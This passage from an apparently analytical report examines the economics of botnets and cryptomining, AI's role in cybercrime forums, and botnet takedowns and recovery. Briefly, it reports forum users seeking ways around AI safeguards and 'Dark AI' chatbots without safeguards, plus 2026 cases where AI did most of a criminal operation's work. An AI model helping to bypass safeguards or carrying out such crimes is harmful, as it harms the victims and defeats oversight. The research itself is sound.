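Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil also read criminals' discussions of mining on underground forums for their 2019 study of Monero campaigns. A ready-made Monero miner, already disguised, cost $35 on average. One website built a customized miner for $13, and some programmers charged nothing up front but took 2% of the coins. Buyers could also get a complete package with a guarantee period and maintenance, including updates to new versions.

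The infected machines usually cost more than the program. Putman and colleagues give prices from around 2011 of $7 to $180 per 1,000 installations, and take $93.50 as the average. At that price, a beginner could have bought a $35 miner and had it installed on 1,000 machines for about $130 in total. They also put a Mirai package at under $30 and a guide to building a botnet at under $600.

At $93.50 per 1,000, installing a miner on 10,000 PCs would cost $935. As noted earlier, 10,000 PCs mining Bitcoin made about $100 a day at the peak and less than $10 a day by early 2014. A buyer would have earned the money back in about ten days at the peak, but in 2014 it would have taken more than three months, and the buyer would have lost machines in the meantime. This comparison is rough because the prices and earnings come from different years, but it suggests that a beginner could buy everything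 needed to start and still lose money through bad timing.

Buyers also have to find an honest seller. Collier and colleagues call the underground markets "scam-ridden", and Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams in 2026, many of them fake offers of access to the AI model Claude. Some forums have systems for rating sellers and holding payments, which help a buyer who can't judge the goods. Low prices also help, because a buyer cheated out of $35 can easily try again. If two sellers in three were frauds (an invented rate), a buyer choosing at random would spend $105 on average to get one working $35 miner.

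### What high earners did differently

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found large differences in earnings among campaigns that bought help, which suggests that buying was not all it took. Of the campaigns that earned under 100 XMR, 1.3% showed signs of having paid a botnet's operator to install their malware, compared with 13.3% of those that earned over 10,000 XMR.

Those percentages represent few campaigns, since 13.3% of the top group is only two. Across all the earnings groups, the figures correspond to 38 campaigns that paid for installations. Twelve of the 38, or 32%, earned at least 100 XMR, compared with about 10% of the other campaigns. Paying campaigns were therefore roughly three times as likely to earn that much, but most of them still earned less.

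It's hard to say how much of this advantage came from renting, because operators who were already making money could better afford to rent. The researchers could also recognize only a few rental services, so some campaigns that seemed independent may have been using services they missed.

High-earning campaigns were also more likely to survive Monero's algorithm change in April 2018, partly because a campaign that lasts longer collects more payments. Maintenance was for sale, and a buyer might have received the necessary update without understanding the change. Many operators evidently didn't buy it, or thought their campaigns earned too little to justify the expense.

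Using free mining software doesn't seem to have limited operators' earnings, and those who earned more apparently didn't do it by writing a better miner. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found standard mining programs, which honest miners also use, in 30% of campaigns that earned between 1,000 and 10,000 XMR, but in only 9% of the lowest earners.

### Six conditions for a crime to grow

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship and divides its growth into six parts, which Hughes and colleagues describe as stages. This model can be used to separate what a criminal can buy from what they can't. The examples below apply it to the thefts in earlier sections.

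| Stage | Example in the theft of computing power | Can a newcomer buy or copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Millions of cameras with factory passwords | No need, since they are there for everyone |
| Barriers to entry | Writing malware that runs on many kinds of device | Yes, often cheaply or free |
| Paths to scale | Infected devices that search for more devices | Yes, though paid installations cost more as numbers grow |
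| Bottlenecks | Keeping servers online and getting paid | Partly |
| Weak defenders | Owners who never notice, pools that won't ban wallets | No |
| Saturation | Rival operators competing for the same devices | No, and every new buyer makes it worse |

The market helps beginners most at the second stage. It helps much less at later stages, and it may hurt established operators by letting in more competitors. A crime can therefore be easy to start even if few people get far in it.

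Money also limits growth. Light Blue Touchpaper points out that a malware gang can't raise outside investment, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. A beginner has no profits yet, and no bank will lend money for this. Someone with $130 can try mining on 1,000 machines, but a million machines at the same price would cost $93,500.

### The dull work of keeping a service running

The fourth stage, bottlenecks, involves a lot of tedious work. Collier and colleagues conducted eleven interviews, some with the same people more than once, with people who ran booters, services that flood a website with traffic for a fee. They also read discussions in an archive of 25 forums and chat channels. Asked how they spent their time, most interviewees described routine upkeep. They rented and configured servers, moved them when hosting companies shut them down, and dealt with customers who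 couldn't get the service to work.

Booters were short of people willing and competent to manage servers. When one of these people left, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers. Many groups lacked the technical skill to automate this work, even though the market had made such skill seem unnecessary.

The people doing this work often didn't know why their methods worked. Collier and colleagues compare the operators' knowledge to folk wisdom, made up of rules of thumb that they pass on to each other and adjust by trial and error. This is good evidence that someone can run a criminal service without really understanding computers. But they have to learn the rules from somebody and keep applying them after the work stops being interesting.

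Many people did not keep going. One former provider lost all motivation after almost a year, and another person wrote that they had deleted their Mirai botnet because they were bored. Boredom can shorten *T*, the time a success lasts, even without police action.

These findings come mainly from booters, which have customers to support. A miner has no customers, but somebody still has to replace lost machines and update the software. Renting capacity avoids some of this work but makes the renter dependent on whoever does it. One booter provider said 70% of its power came from other services. If a large supplier closes, many businesses that seem separate can close too.

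The war in Ukraine was an unusual test of what happens when people get attack tools for free. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, a group called the IT Army of Ukraine gave volunteers tools, guides and lists of Russian targets through a channel with more than 200,000 subscribers. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, tracked attacks on websites in both countries and found that they rose sharply, mostly against minor targets, but that interest clearly faded within a few weeks. The attackers were trying to disrupt or deface websites, not gather computers, and few could have expected to make money. Still, people evidently found it much easier to get the tools and instructions than to find a reason to keep using them.

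### A low-skilled gang with 30,000 machines

The 8220 Gang is perhaps the best example of an operator that reached a large scale with borrowed technology. *8220 Gang Massively Expands Cloud Botnet to 30,000 Infected Hosts* (Hegel, 2022), written for the security company SentinelOne, calls it one of many "low-skill" gangs that infect cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. Its botnet had about 2,000 machines in mid-2021 and, a year later, roughly 30,000 that Hegel described as potentially infected.

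The 8220 Gang got into servers through publicly known flaws and by guessing passwords from a list of about 450 logins. Its first miner was a modified version of another gang's, and a later one was a modified version of XMRig, a free mining program. The script that infected each server worked, even though it was messy, full of leftover functions and did nothing to avoid detection. Many amateur groups used the same script, so Hegel warned researchers against assuming that every copy belonged to the gang.

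Security companies' judgments of skill should be treated with some caution. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that reports call almost all cybercrimes sophisticated, including very ordinary ones, because the people involved have incentives to do so. Victims would rather say they lost to a brilliant attacker than to a careless one, and security companies can sell more if attackers seem formidable. SentinelOne's "low-skill" label goes against that incentive, which makes it somewhat more believable.

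Other accounts credit the gang with more skill. Microsoft said the gang had actively updated its techniques over the previous year, according to Security Affairs. KPMG (2024) described a shift to "more sophisticated tactics", but its examples are attacks on well-known flaws, one of them catalogued in 2017. The gang seems to have become better at using other people's discoveries, but there is little sign that it started making its own.

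The gang did have about five years of practice before its botnet reached 30,000 machines, since it had been active since 2017. Groups using the script also changed it several times a month. The gang is therefore good evidence that an operator can do without much technical skill, but not that it can do without practical knowledge. The number of machines also doesn't show how much the gang earned.

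Experienced operators can still make basic mistakes, but their campaigns can survive them. The operator of another cloud campaign accidentally exposed a list of the machines it had broken into, along with their credentials. Datadog Security Labs found the list and promptly reported it to the cloud providers, but the campaign was still active on 30 January 2024.

### Do AI tools supply the missing skill?

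A beginner who can't program and doesn't want to trust a seller might now ask an AI model to write the malware. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels covering over 15 years. They searched for terms such as "LLM" and "Claude" and kept only a small part of the archive, 97,895 discussions that started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

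The researchers used software to sort these discussions by subject, then read 3,203 of them closely. They chose some at random and some by subject, and an AI model picked out others that seemed to be about writing programs with AI. The model labelled only 106 discussions as describing how AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but when the researchers checked its detailed labels, nearly all were wrong, so they didn't rely on them.

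The discussions contained little evidence that AI was turning beginners into capable criminals. Many people asked for free access to "Dark AI" products, chatbots advertised as having no safeguards, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had built working tools with them. The apparent developers of one product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. People who could already program did find AI useful, mostly for writing ordinary software for their jobs or hobbies. They knew what to ask for and could recognize mistakes in its answers.

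Safeguards on the mainstream models also hindered users. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Users could run open-weight models instead, but found them slower and much less capable.

AI couldn't make beginners good at cybercrime, and Hughes and colleagues' explanation is that getting started already took little technical skill. Beginners had ready-made scripts that worked, so a chatbot that produced unreliable code had little to offer them. Their main obstacle was the business side of cybercrime.

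The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it can't rule out successes that people kept to themselves, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to stay quiet. The researchers reply that if AI had made a big difference, somebody would have started selling tools or guides based on it. This argument is fairly convincing for methods worth selling, but less so for someone who uses an AI agent to run one small mining operation and has no use for customers.

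### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 discussions. The original sample averages about 2,600 discussions a month, and the added seven months about 11,000. The researchers may not have collected the data in exactly the same way in both periods, but interest in AI had clearly grown.

The biggest change was that forum members began using Claude to write programs on a large scale, much as legitimate companies did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others finished a project with AI's help but couldn't make money from it. The researchers concluded that AI coding was now common in the underground but that only people who already had skills used it effectively.

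This later evidence is weaker than the evidence from the first part of the study. An AI model picked out 548 of the 575 discussions the researchers read. They had earlier warned that discussions chosen this way are misleading if used alone, because the model overwhelmingly selects conversations about programming with AI. So the 2026 sample may exaggerate how much of the forums' AI use was programming. Mentions of Claude, counted separately, also rose quickly in early 2026, which supports the finding that more people were using it.

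AI agents would make the most difference if they took over the dull upkeep, because it is hard to find competent people to do it. In the data up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents to set up servers or manage botnets. In 2026 they found some discussion of agents, mostly for routine administration and for running fake accounts. The change is small, but it affects the kind of work that had driven some operators to quit.

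In two cases from 2026, the botnet that Trend Micro reported and the credential theft that Google described in September, AI did most of the work. These cases are good evidence of what AI can do for an operator, but they don't show whether a beginner could have done the criminal's share of the work in the first or written the attacker's instructions in the second. They are also compatible with the forum study, which describes what was typical on open forums and ends in July, because a few capable people can use a technology successfully before it helps most beginners.

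### Does borrowed knowledge count?

The strongest reason to doubt that stealing computing power takes little knowledge is that somebody had to find the weakness, write the malware and keep the servers running, even if the buyers know little about how to do these things. A customer's ability to rent a botnet therefore doesn't show that botnets are simple.

History partly supports this objection. Before there was much of a market, computer crime was largely limited to people with considerable skill. Even the sellers rely heavily on other people's work. According to Hughes and colleagues, academics, security companies and governments discover most new kinds of flaw, and the criminal underground rarely does. The people who built the first large botnets also had knowledge of their own. Mirai's makers could program, and whoever ran Kimwolf had found a new way into home networks.

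Someone who knows little can still get computing power by relying on other people's knowledge, as long as newcomers have access to it, and they often do. Collier and colleagues note that forums have to stay easy to join because they depend on new members, and most people with a job could afford the prices above.

Copying supports this reply better than renting does. A customer needs money and a way to pay, and the seller can refuse them, cheat them, raise the price or get arrested. Published code has none of these drawbacks. Anyone who downloaded Mirai could use it without its makers' permission, and one operator who apparently added nothing to the code built a botnet about as large as the original. The 8220 Gang grew with a script that its rivals were also using.

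Copied knowledge tends to be old, however. Hughes and colleagues observed that sellers give their methods away once they no longer work well, so a beginner who relies on free tools often gets what paying customers have finished with. Everyone else can copy the same tools and go after the same machines, which helps explain why so many mining campaigns start and so few earn much. Someone also has to adapt a copied tool when conditions change. A person who downloaded Mirai after an internet provider had blocked it would have had all of its makers' code but still couldn't have gotten into devices on that provider's network.

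## How often are these operations detected and dismantled, and do they return?

An operator who has bought or copied everything needed to start can still lose the stolen machines if someone notices the theft. The device's owner, the customer who pays the bill, a provider, a researcher or the police could notice it, but any of them can easily miss it.

Stolen processing may only slow a computer a little, so its owner may not notice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, people whose computers belonged to Sality, a botnet that ran for more than 20 years, typically didn't know it. Malware can also stop owners from finding out. Conficker, a self-spreading program that appeared in 2008, switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocked access to security websites.

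Warning the owner of an infected computer doesn't always help. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that two North American internet providers had warned customers about Conficker. Some customers ignored repeated warnings, and others cleaned their computers but were soon reinfected.

Paying customers can notice theft on their bills, but METR had no bill to check, so its thief could go unnoticed for three weeks. Cloud providers can see unusual activity in an account, but honest customers do unusual things too, and Parks had a story ready when his providers asked. Internet providers can identify infected customers if somebody gives them the IP addresses, but they have to pay to contact those customers and gain little from it.

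Researchers can detect only the botnet activity that reaches their instruments. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, examines Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. The researchers collected lists of neighbours from infected devices, and also set up roughly 2,000 internet addresses to answer anyone who tried to connect. The lists included 172,706 devices that never tried to connect to any of those addresses. A larger set of about 80,000 monitored addresses detected almost all of them, missing only 6,065. But Mozi is easy to find this way because it searches for victims at random. A botnet like XCPE, which reached its victims through shops, might never contact a monitored address.

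Police usually depend on one of the others to report the theft. Even then, they have to decide it matters more than their other cases, and the victims, servers and suspect may all be in different countries.

### Time to detection, takedown and arrest

The table compares the cases with the clearest dates. All times run from the start of the operation, as far as anyone knows it.

| Operation | Began | Somebody noticed after | Operator lost access after | First arrest after |
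|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's thief | March 2026 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | None reported |
| Mirai | August 2016 | Under 2 months | No single takedown | About 7 months, over one attack |
| Kimwolf | October 2025 | Under 2 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| Parks | January 2021 | Under 8 months | 8 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Mykolaiv suspect | 2021 | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Conficker | 2008 | Unknown | About 3 months | Over 2 years |
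| Sality | 2003 or earlier | Unknown | 23 years | None |

The operator lost access upon detection only at METR, where the victim could end the theft by replacing a key. In the other cases, the person who noticed couldn't simply cut the operator off. Providers suspended Parks's accounts, but he opened new ones.

The two fastest arrests followed attacks that disrupted other people's services. Mirai and Kimwolf flooded websites and networks with traffic, which drew attention and gave many companies a reason to help investigators. An operator who only wanted computing power would not need to launch such attacks. The Mykolaiv suspect and Parks mined quietly, and neither was arrested until at least two years after starting.

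The start dates for Conficker and Sality are the dates when somebody first spotted them. Nobody can say how long either had been spreading by then, so we can't use these cases to measure how quickly people detect a new botnet.

### How takedowns work

The simplest way to take down a botnet is to seize its command servers. Police can get a court order and collect the machines, or ask the hosting company to disconnect them. This works well if there are few servers and they are all in places where the authorities cooperate.

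Defenders can also take over the domain names that lead infected devices to those servers. If the organization that manages a name cooperates, defenders can point the name at a sinkhole, which is a server they control. Infected devices then connect to the sinkhole and receive no orders. The sinkhole doesn't remove the malware, but it records each device's address, so defenders can count infections and try to warn the owners.

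Conficker made this much harder. Every day, infected computers generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact each one. The operators needed to register only one name to regain control, but defenders had to block all 250. A group of companies and researchers formed in January 2009 to block the names and mostly succeeded. In March, the operators used two small mistakes by the group to update part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 names a day, spread over about a hundred endings like ".com", and could pass updates directly between infected machines.

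Other operators use several kinds of connection at once. *Disrupting Glassworm*, from CrowdStrike, which often does the technical work in takedowns, describes a botnet with four separate command channels, designed to survive the loss of any one.

Takedowns require a lot of preparation. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) says that GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet used for bank theft, was disrupted after months of technical analysis, legal work and investigation. Even so, a year later Asghari and colleagues described the result as a tug of war between attackers and defenders.

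An operator who is not arrested can build a new botnet after the last one ends. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies the Russian Pyotr Levashov as the main person behind Kelihos and two earlier botnets, Waledac and Storm. Storm started around 2006, so he had been running botnets for about eleven years when police arrested him and defenders sinkholed Kelihos in 2017.

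Police sometimes combine all of these methods. In the operation against Avalanche, a network that had sent malware by email since 2009, they arrested five suspects and defenders sinkholed about 800,000 domains, according to IBTimes UK's *Cybercrime network Avalanche brought down by global operation*.

### Sality

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to programs and spread when people copied them to another computer. CrowdStrike's *Who is Salty Spider (Sality)?* dates the first peer-to-peer version to 2008. Two peer-to-peer networks run by the same operator were still active in August 2026.

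CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) gives two reasons Sality lasted so long. It had no central server to seize, and it kept spreading on its own through shared folders and USB drives, so the operator didn't have to send deceptive emails or look for new software flaws.

Sality doesn't seem to have made its operator rich. For the last eight years it mainly installed a program that replaces any cryptocurrency address the victim copies with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimates that this program stole at least $150,000, or about $19,000 a year. The operator had other sources of income, including other malware that Sality installed, but nobody has published a figure for them.

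The operator occasionally used the botnet to attack websites. The day after the Russian invasion of Ukraine began, the operator attacked a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing it. Another target was a Russian cryptocurrency exchange. CrowdStrike suspects a personal grievance in that case, because the operator finished the attack program seconds before uploading it. These attacks were as careless as Kimwolf's, but this operator faced no consequences for them.

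Europol says that Sality gave its operator access to as many as one million machines at its peak (*Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Kapko writes that the botnet infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime (*Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, 2026). That figure is probably too high, because Europol counted 11 million internet addresses, not devices.

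By the takedown on 31 August 2026, only about 15,000 machines were left. To cut them off, CrowdStrike exploited how Sality's machines kept in touch. Each machine had a list of "super peers", infected computers that others could reach directly. Every 40 minutes it checked whether they still answered, and eventually dropped any that didn't. Sality never checked whether a newcomer was infected, so any computer that gave the right reply could get onto the list.

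CrowdStrike's computers could therefore join the network, get the real super peers removed from the lists and take their places. The company started with the super peers because they passed orders to the other machines. Most of those machines were behind firewalls, so CrowdStrike couldn't contact them and had to wait for them to check in with its sinkholes before clearing their lists. Meanwhile, police in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against the web addresses from which infected machines could still have downloaded new malware.

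Sality's operator couldn't repair the weakness because the malware embedded itself in other programs. A new version would have competed with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet instead of improving it.

A CrowdStrike researcher called the Sality takeover the company's most complex botnet takeover ever (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). Europol had been helping to remove parts of Sality's infrastructure since 2017. But difficulty may not fully explain why the takeover didn't happen until 2026. The weakness had been there for about 20 years, and defenders had used the same general method on GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. Defenders also have to choose their targets, and a shrinking botnet that stole fairly small sums was probably a low priority, which may have protected Sality's operator as much as the peer-to-peer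 design did.

Nobody was arrested, and the authorities haven't named the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in the Bashkortostan region of Russia. Kapko reports CrowdStrike's view that the botnet can't be recovered, and Martin says it isn't clear whether the operator will try to rebuild or replace it. Even if CrowdStrike is right, the operator could still build a new botnet. Malware that Sality installed stays on the machines until their owners remove it, so the operator may still receive some stolen payments.

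### How quickly services come back

The best measurements of recovery come from studies of booters. These attack services advertise openly, so researchers can list nearly all of them and check every week which ones still work.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines booters before and after two rounds of domain seizures. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, which took about half of all working booters offline. Over half of the seized sites returned, after a median of one day. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, and all of those booters returned, after a median of two days.

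The seizures still did some damage. The new sites looked much like the old ones but got 80 to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% after the first round and hardly at all after the second. The overall effect on attacks lasted at most about six weeks.

A botnet can recover quickly if the way it infected devices still works. Kimwolf regained two million devices within a couple of days for this reason. Otherwise, a botnet may take longer to recover than a website, because replacing a website is easier than infecting thousands of devices again.

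Advertising was much cheaper and, for a while, worked at least as well. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in the UK that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Many booter customers wrongly believe that they aren't breaking the law, so the criminals had been getting some of their business from people who didn't know the law, and telling those people reduced that business.

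### Three malware operations after a takedown

Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *Marked for Disruption* that three malware operations reacted very differently when police and companies tried to take them down in late 2015. The researchers used records of downloads from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled one day a week for a year.

Defenders ran a 60-day sinkhole against Dridex, malware that stole banking details. During that time, Dridex used more servers in more countries, and more people downloaded it. It didn't begin to decline until the following March. Perhaps the operators were retaliating, or had moved to servers the defenders didn't know about. The sinkhole may also have covered only the servers that sent commands, not those that delivered the malware.

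Dorkbot, which stole data and installed other malware, used far fewer servers just after police and companies seized some of its infrastructure. But its activity had always varied widely, and researchers found no lasting effect.

Upatre, a program that installs other malware, showed the clearest decline. Its main customer was Dyre, another bank-theft operation. In November 2015, Russian police arrested people in Moscow who were behind Dyre, and Upatre's activity fell sharply over the next few weeks. The following April, Upatre switched from hijacked email services to large numbers of automatically generated domain names.

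Three cases can't establish which method works best, and there was no comparison group of similar operations left alone. The researchers also tracked types of malware, not individual operators, so a fall in activity could mean that one gang gave up or that several did slightly less. Still, the results fit an earlier study by Edwards and others of spam from internet providers. According to Ife and colleagues, that study found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and that those involving a seizure had the most lasting effects.

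### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have run a series of takedowns called Operation Endgame. The takedowns mostly target malware that criminals rent to others, who use it to steal passwords, take control of computers or install ransomware.

| Date | Main result | Suspects |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Six malware families disrupted | Eight added to Europol's most-wanted list |
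| May 2025 | Over 300 servers taken down | Arrest warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium disrupted | One arrest |
| June 2026 | 326 servers and 142 domains | No figure |
| November 2026 | 235 servers and 257 domains | No figure |

The figures suggest that police can identify many more people than they can quickly detain, though they don't cover every arrest in the operation. A Dutch police officer told reporters in 2024 that "nobody is unfindable, even online", but finding a suspect is little use if the suspect's country won't hand them over. The figures come from Fortune (2024), Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025), TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*, Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* and Otto's *International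 operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

The number of servers taken down shows how much the police did, but it is weaker evidence of how much crime they prevented. In June 2026, police targeted StealC, a program that steals passwords, among others. Dutch police found more than 24 million logins, taken from at least 384,000 computers, on servers seized in that operation, according to the Dutch National Police's *Operation Endgame*. Five months later, investigators took down another 102 StealC servers. It's unclear whether the operators had set these up since June or the police had missed them the first time.

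Other malware has more clearly returned. TechRadar reports that DanaBot resurfaced after an earlier Endgame takedown. Police in several countries disrupted Emotet in January 2021. A headline linked from ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* refers to Emotet's "latest resurgence" after a three-month break. Emotet evidently stopped and restarted at some point, but the headline is undated, so it doesn't show how long the effects of the 2021 takedown lasted.

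Some operations run for years before anyone takes them down. Gootloader, targeted in November 2026, had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018, according to Otto. The Dutch National Police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) attributes its long run to complex methods that the operators kept changing.

### Infected machines that nobody controls

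Taking a botnet away from its operator leaves the machines infected. Asghari and colleagues used almost six years of sinkhole records to measure how quickly people cleaned up Conficker. Conficker was an unusually good test because its operators had abandoned it and weren't replacing the machines they lost.

Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker six years after defenders took control of the botnet. The number of infections fell by 37% a year in the median country and by about 23% in the slowest ones. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than overall use of the old Windows versions that Conficker infected.

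Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries with and without such centres and found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how far it spread or how quickly it declined. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it was no longer dangerous. How common pirated software was and how developed a country's computing was together explained 78% of the differences in how widespread Conficker became among vulnerable computers. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off updates because they fear that an update will disable their copy.

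At Conficker's rate of decline, 37% a year, a botnet of one million machines would shrink to 15,000 in about nine years without any takedown. The comparison with Sality is loose because Sality was still spreading, but old computers going out of use could easily account for most of its losses.

The Mozi botnet hasn't shrunk much, even though someone sent its devices an update in late 2023 that removed the malware. The sender could have been the Chinese authorities or Mozi's own makers. In 2025, Mohammed and colleagues still found about 12,500 infected devices a day, although many people had thought the update ended the botnet. Earlier studies had found averages of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

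The median infection lasted about ten hours. The botnet survived because infected devices kept searching for new devices to infect and carried a copy of the malware to pass on. A small number of long-lasting devices kept the network connected. Only 83 devices were active for the whole study, and 71% of all the others had listed at least one of those 83 as a neighbour.

Nobody seems to be in charge of the Mozi botnet any more. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions and no new commands over several months, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. Yet the number of infections in Pakistan rose sharply in September 2025, perhaps because somebody there had connected a batch of old devices. The researchers warn that Mozi's makers could take control again.

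Neglected computers are easier to take over than well-maintained ones, and even after a successful takedown they are often available to the next operator. Asghari and colleagues compared the IP addresses of machines infected with Conficker and with GameOver Zeus over six weeks in 2014, and found that 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also had Conficker. The overlap was 6% when they compared addresses day by day to reduce errors from changing addresses. Both figures are high, given how small a share of internet users either program had infected.

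### Why nobody knows the rates

There is no sound figure for the share of botnets that are ever disrupted, or the share of operators police ever arrest, because nobody knows how many botnets or operators there are. Counting malware samples doesn't help much, since one gang can produce thousands of them and many gangs can use the same one. Counting infected devices doesn't help either, because a single operator may control ten or a million.

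Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) write in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* that, for crime in general, a smaller share of offenders remains at each stage of the justice system, from report to arrest to prison. They don't estimate the size of this drop for cybercrime.

Booters give a rough idea of how often operators are arrested, because researchers know roughly how many booters there are. In the December 2022 operation, police seized the sites of 48 booters and arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain, or about one person for every seven booters. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters and arrested three operators, or one for every nine. These aren't true arrest rates, because some booters have several operators and others share one. Both figures also come from special operations against the most visible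 services, so the share of all booter operators arrested in an ordinary month is presumably lower. A quiet mining operation should be harder to find than a website that advertises.

These rates are even harder to judge because the record is incomplete. It leaves out operations that nobody noticed, which makes detection look more common than it is, and small early failures, which inflates the apparent success rate.

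Published cases can overstate how often attempts to steal computing power succeed, get noticed and get stopped, because they leave out the attempts nobody noticed. Suppose 1,000 people try, and 900 fail early without leaving a trace. Of the 100 who succeed, 60 are noticed, and police stop 15 of those. The success rate is then 10%, and among the successful operations, 60% are noticed and 15% are stopped. Someone who studied only the 60 published cases would conclude that every attempt succeeds, every success is noticed and 25% are stopped.

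The same problem affects how long operations seem to last. A botnet that has been running unnoticed for ten years would enter the table above only after somebody found it. The table's times to detection are therefore probably too short, even though those for Sality and the Mykolaiv suspect may already seem long.

Because beginners are missing from the known cases, *p* in the earlier formula, the chance that an attempt works, is lower than those cases suggest. Including them could raise or lower *q*, the chance that a failure stops the operator for good. Failures that nobody noticed didn't lead to an arrest, which would lower *q*, but many beginners may have given up after one failure, which would raise it.

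This uncertainty can greatly change the estimated chance of success. Suppose the known cases suggested the same rates as for the capable operator in the earlier example, who succeeds half the time, is stopped by one failure in ten and has a 91% chance of eventual success. If the true success rate, *p*, and the true rate of being stopped after a failure were both ten times lower, that chance would still be about 84%, although the operator would need about 17 attempts on average instead of two. If only *p* were ten times lower, the chance would fall to about 34%.

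## How much useful computation did the criminals get?

The XCPE botnet's 1.3 million television boxes together could probably do only about as much arithmetic as 65 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, was using AI chips equivalent to 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips by dividing the number of simple calculations each can do per second by the number an H100 can do, about 2,000 trillion. If a cheap television box can do 100 billion per second, it takes 20,000 boxes to match one H100. The 100 billion is an assumption and could easily be several times too high or too low. Even if it were ten times too low, XCPE would match only 650 H100s.

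### Memory and slow connections

Weak devices can produce a flood of traffic because only the total matters. If 200,000 devices took part in Mirai's attack on Krebs's blog, each had to send only about 3 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. Relaying a proxy customer's web traffic also takes little computing power.

A large AI model needs much more memory than these devices have. To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to keep its parameters, the numbers that mainly make up the model, in memory. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that was popular in early 2026, has about a trillion parameters. They are commonly compressed to half a byte each, which brings the total to 500 gigabytes (GB), and the text the model is working on takes up some more. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), so a server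 with eight of them has 640 GB and can hold the whole model.

The table assumes that a cheap television box has 2 GB of memory, and that a home PC has 16 GB and can do a trillion calculations per second.

| Machine | Memory | Number needed to hold a 500 GB model | Number needed to match one H100's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television box | 2 GB | 250 | 20,000 |
| Home PC | 16 GB | 32 | 2,000 |
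| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 1 | One-eighth |

The real numbers of boxes and PCs needed would be higher, since each machine needs some memory for its own software. XCPE still had enough total memory for thousands of copies of the model. Running each copy would be difficult, though, because hundreds of boxes would have to work together over home internet connections.

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through every part of the model in order. If it takes a twentieth of a second to send a result from one home to the next, 250 boxes would need 12.5 seconds per token, even if the calculations were instant. An answer of 700 tokens, or about 500 words, would take nearly two and a half hours. The same answer would take 32 home PCs about 19 minutes. The machines could work on many answers at once, which would increase their total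 output but wouldn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

Machines also drop out. In the Mozi botnet, the median infection lasted about ten hours. If infections ended at a constant rate, the chance that every device would last another hour would be about one in 34 million for a group of 250 and about 11% for a group of 32. An operator could keep spare copies of each part of the model, but that takes more machines and software that can switch between them.

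### Jobs that can run on scattered machines

Mining works well on a botnet because the guesses are independent. When a machine disappears, the operator loses only that machine's guesses. Password guessing can be split across machines in the same way.

Some AI work can also be split among many machines, as long as the whole model fits on each one. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 4 GB at half a byte per parameter, so an ordinary PC can run it. Such a model is far less capable than one with a trillion parameters. An operator with 10,000 infected PCs could run a copy on each and give every copy a different document to summarize.

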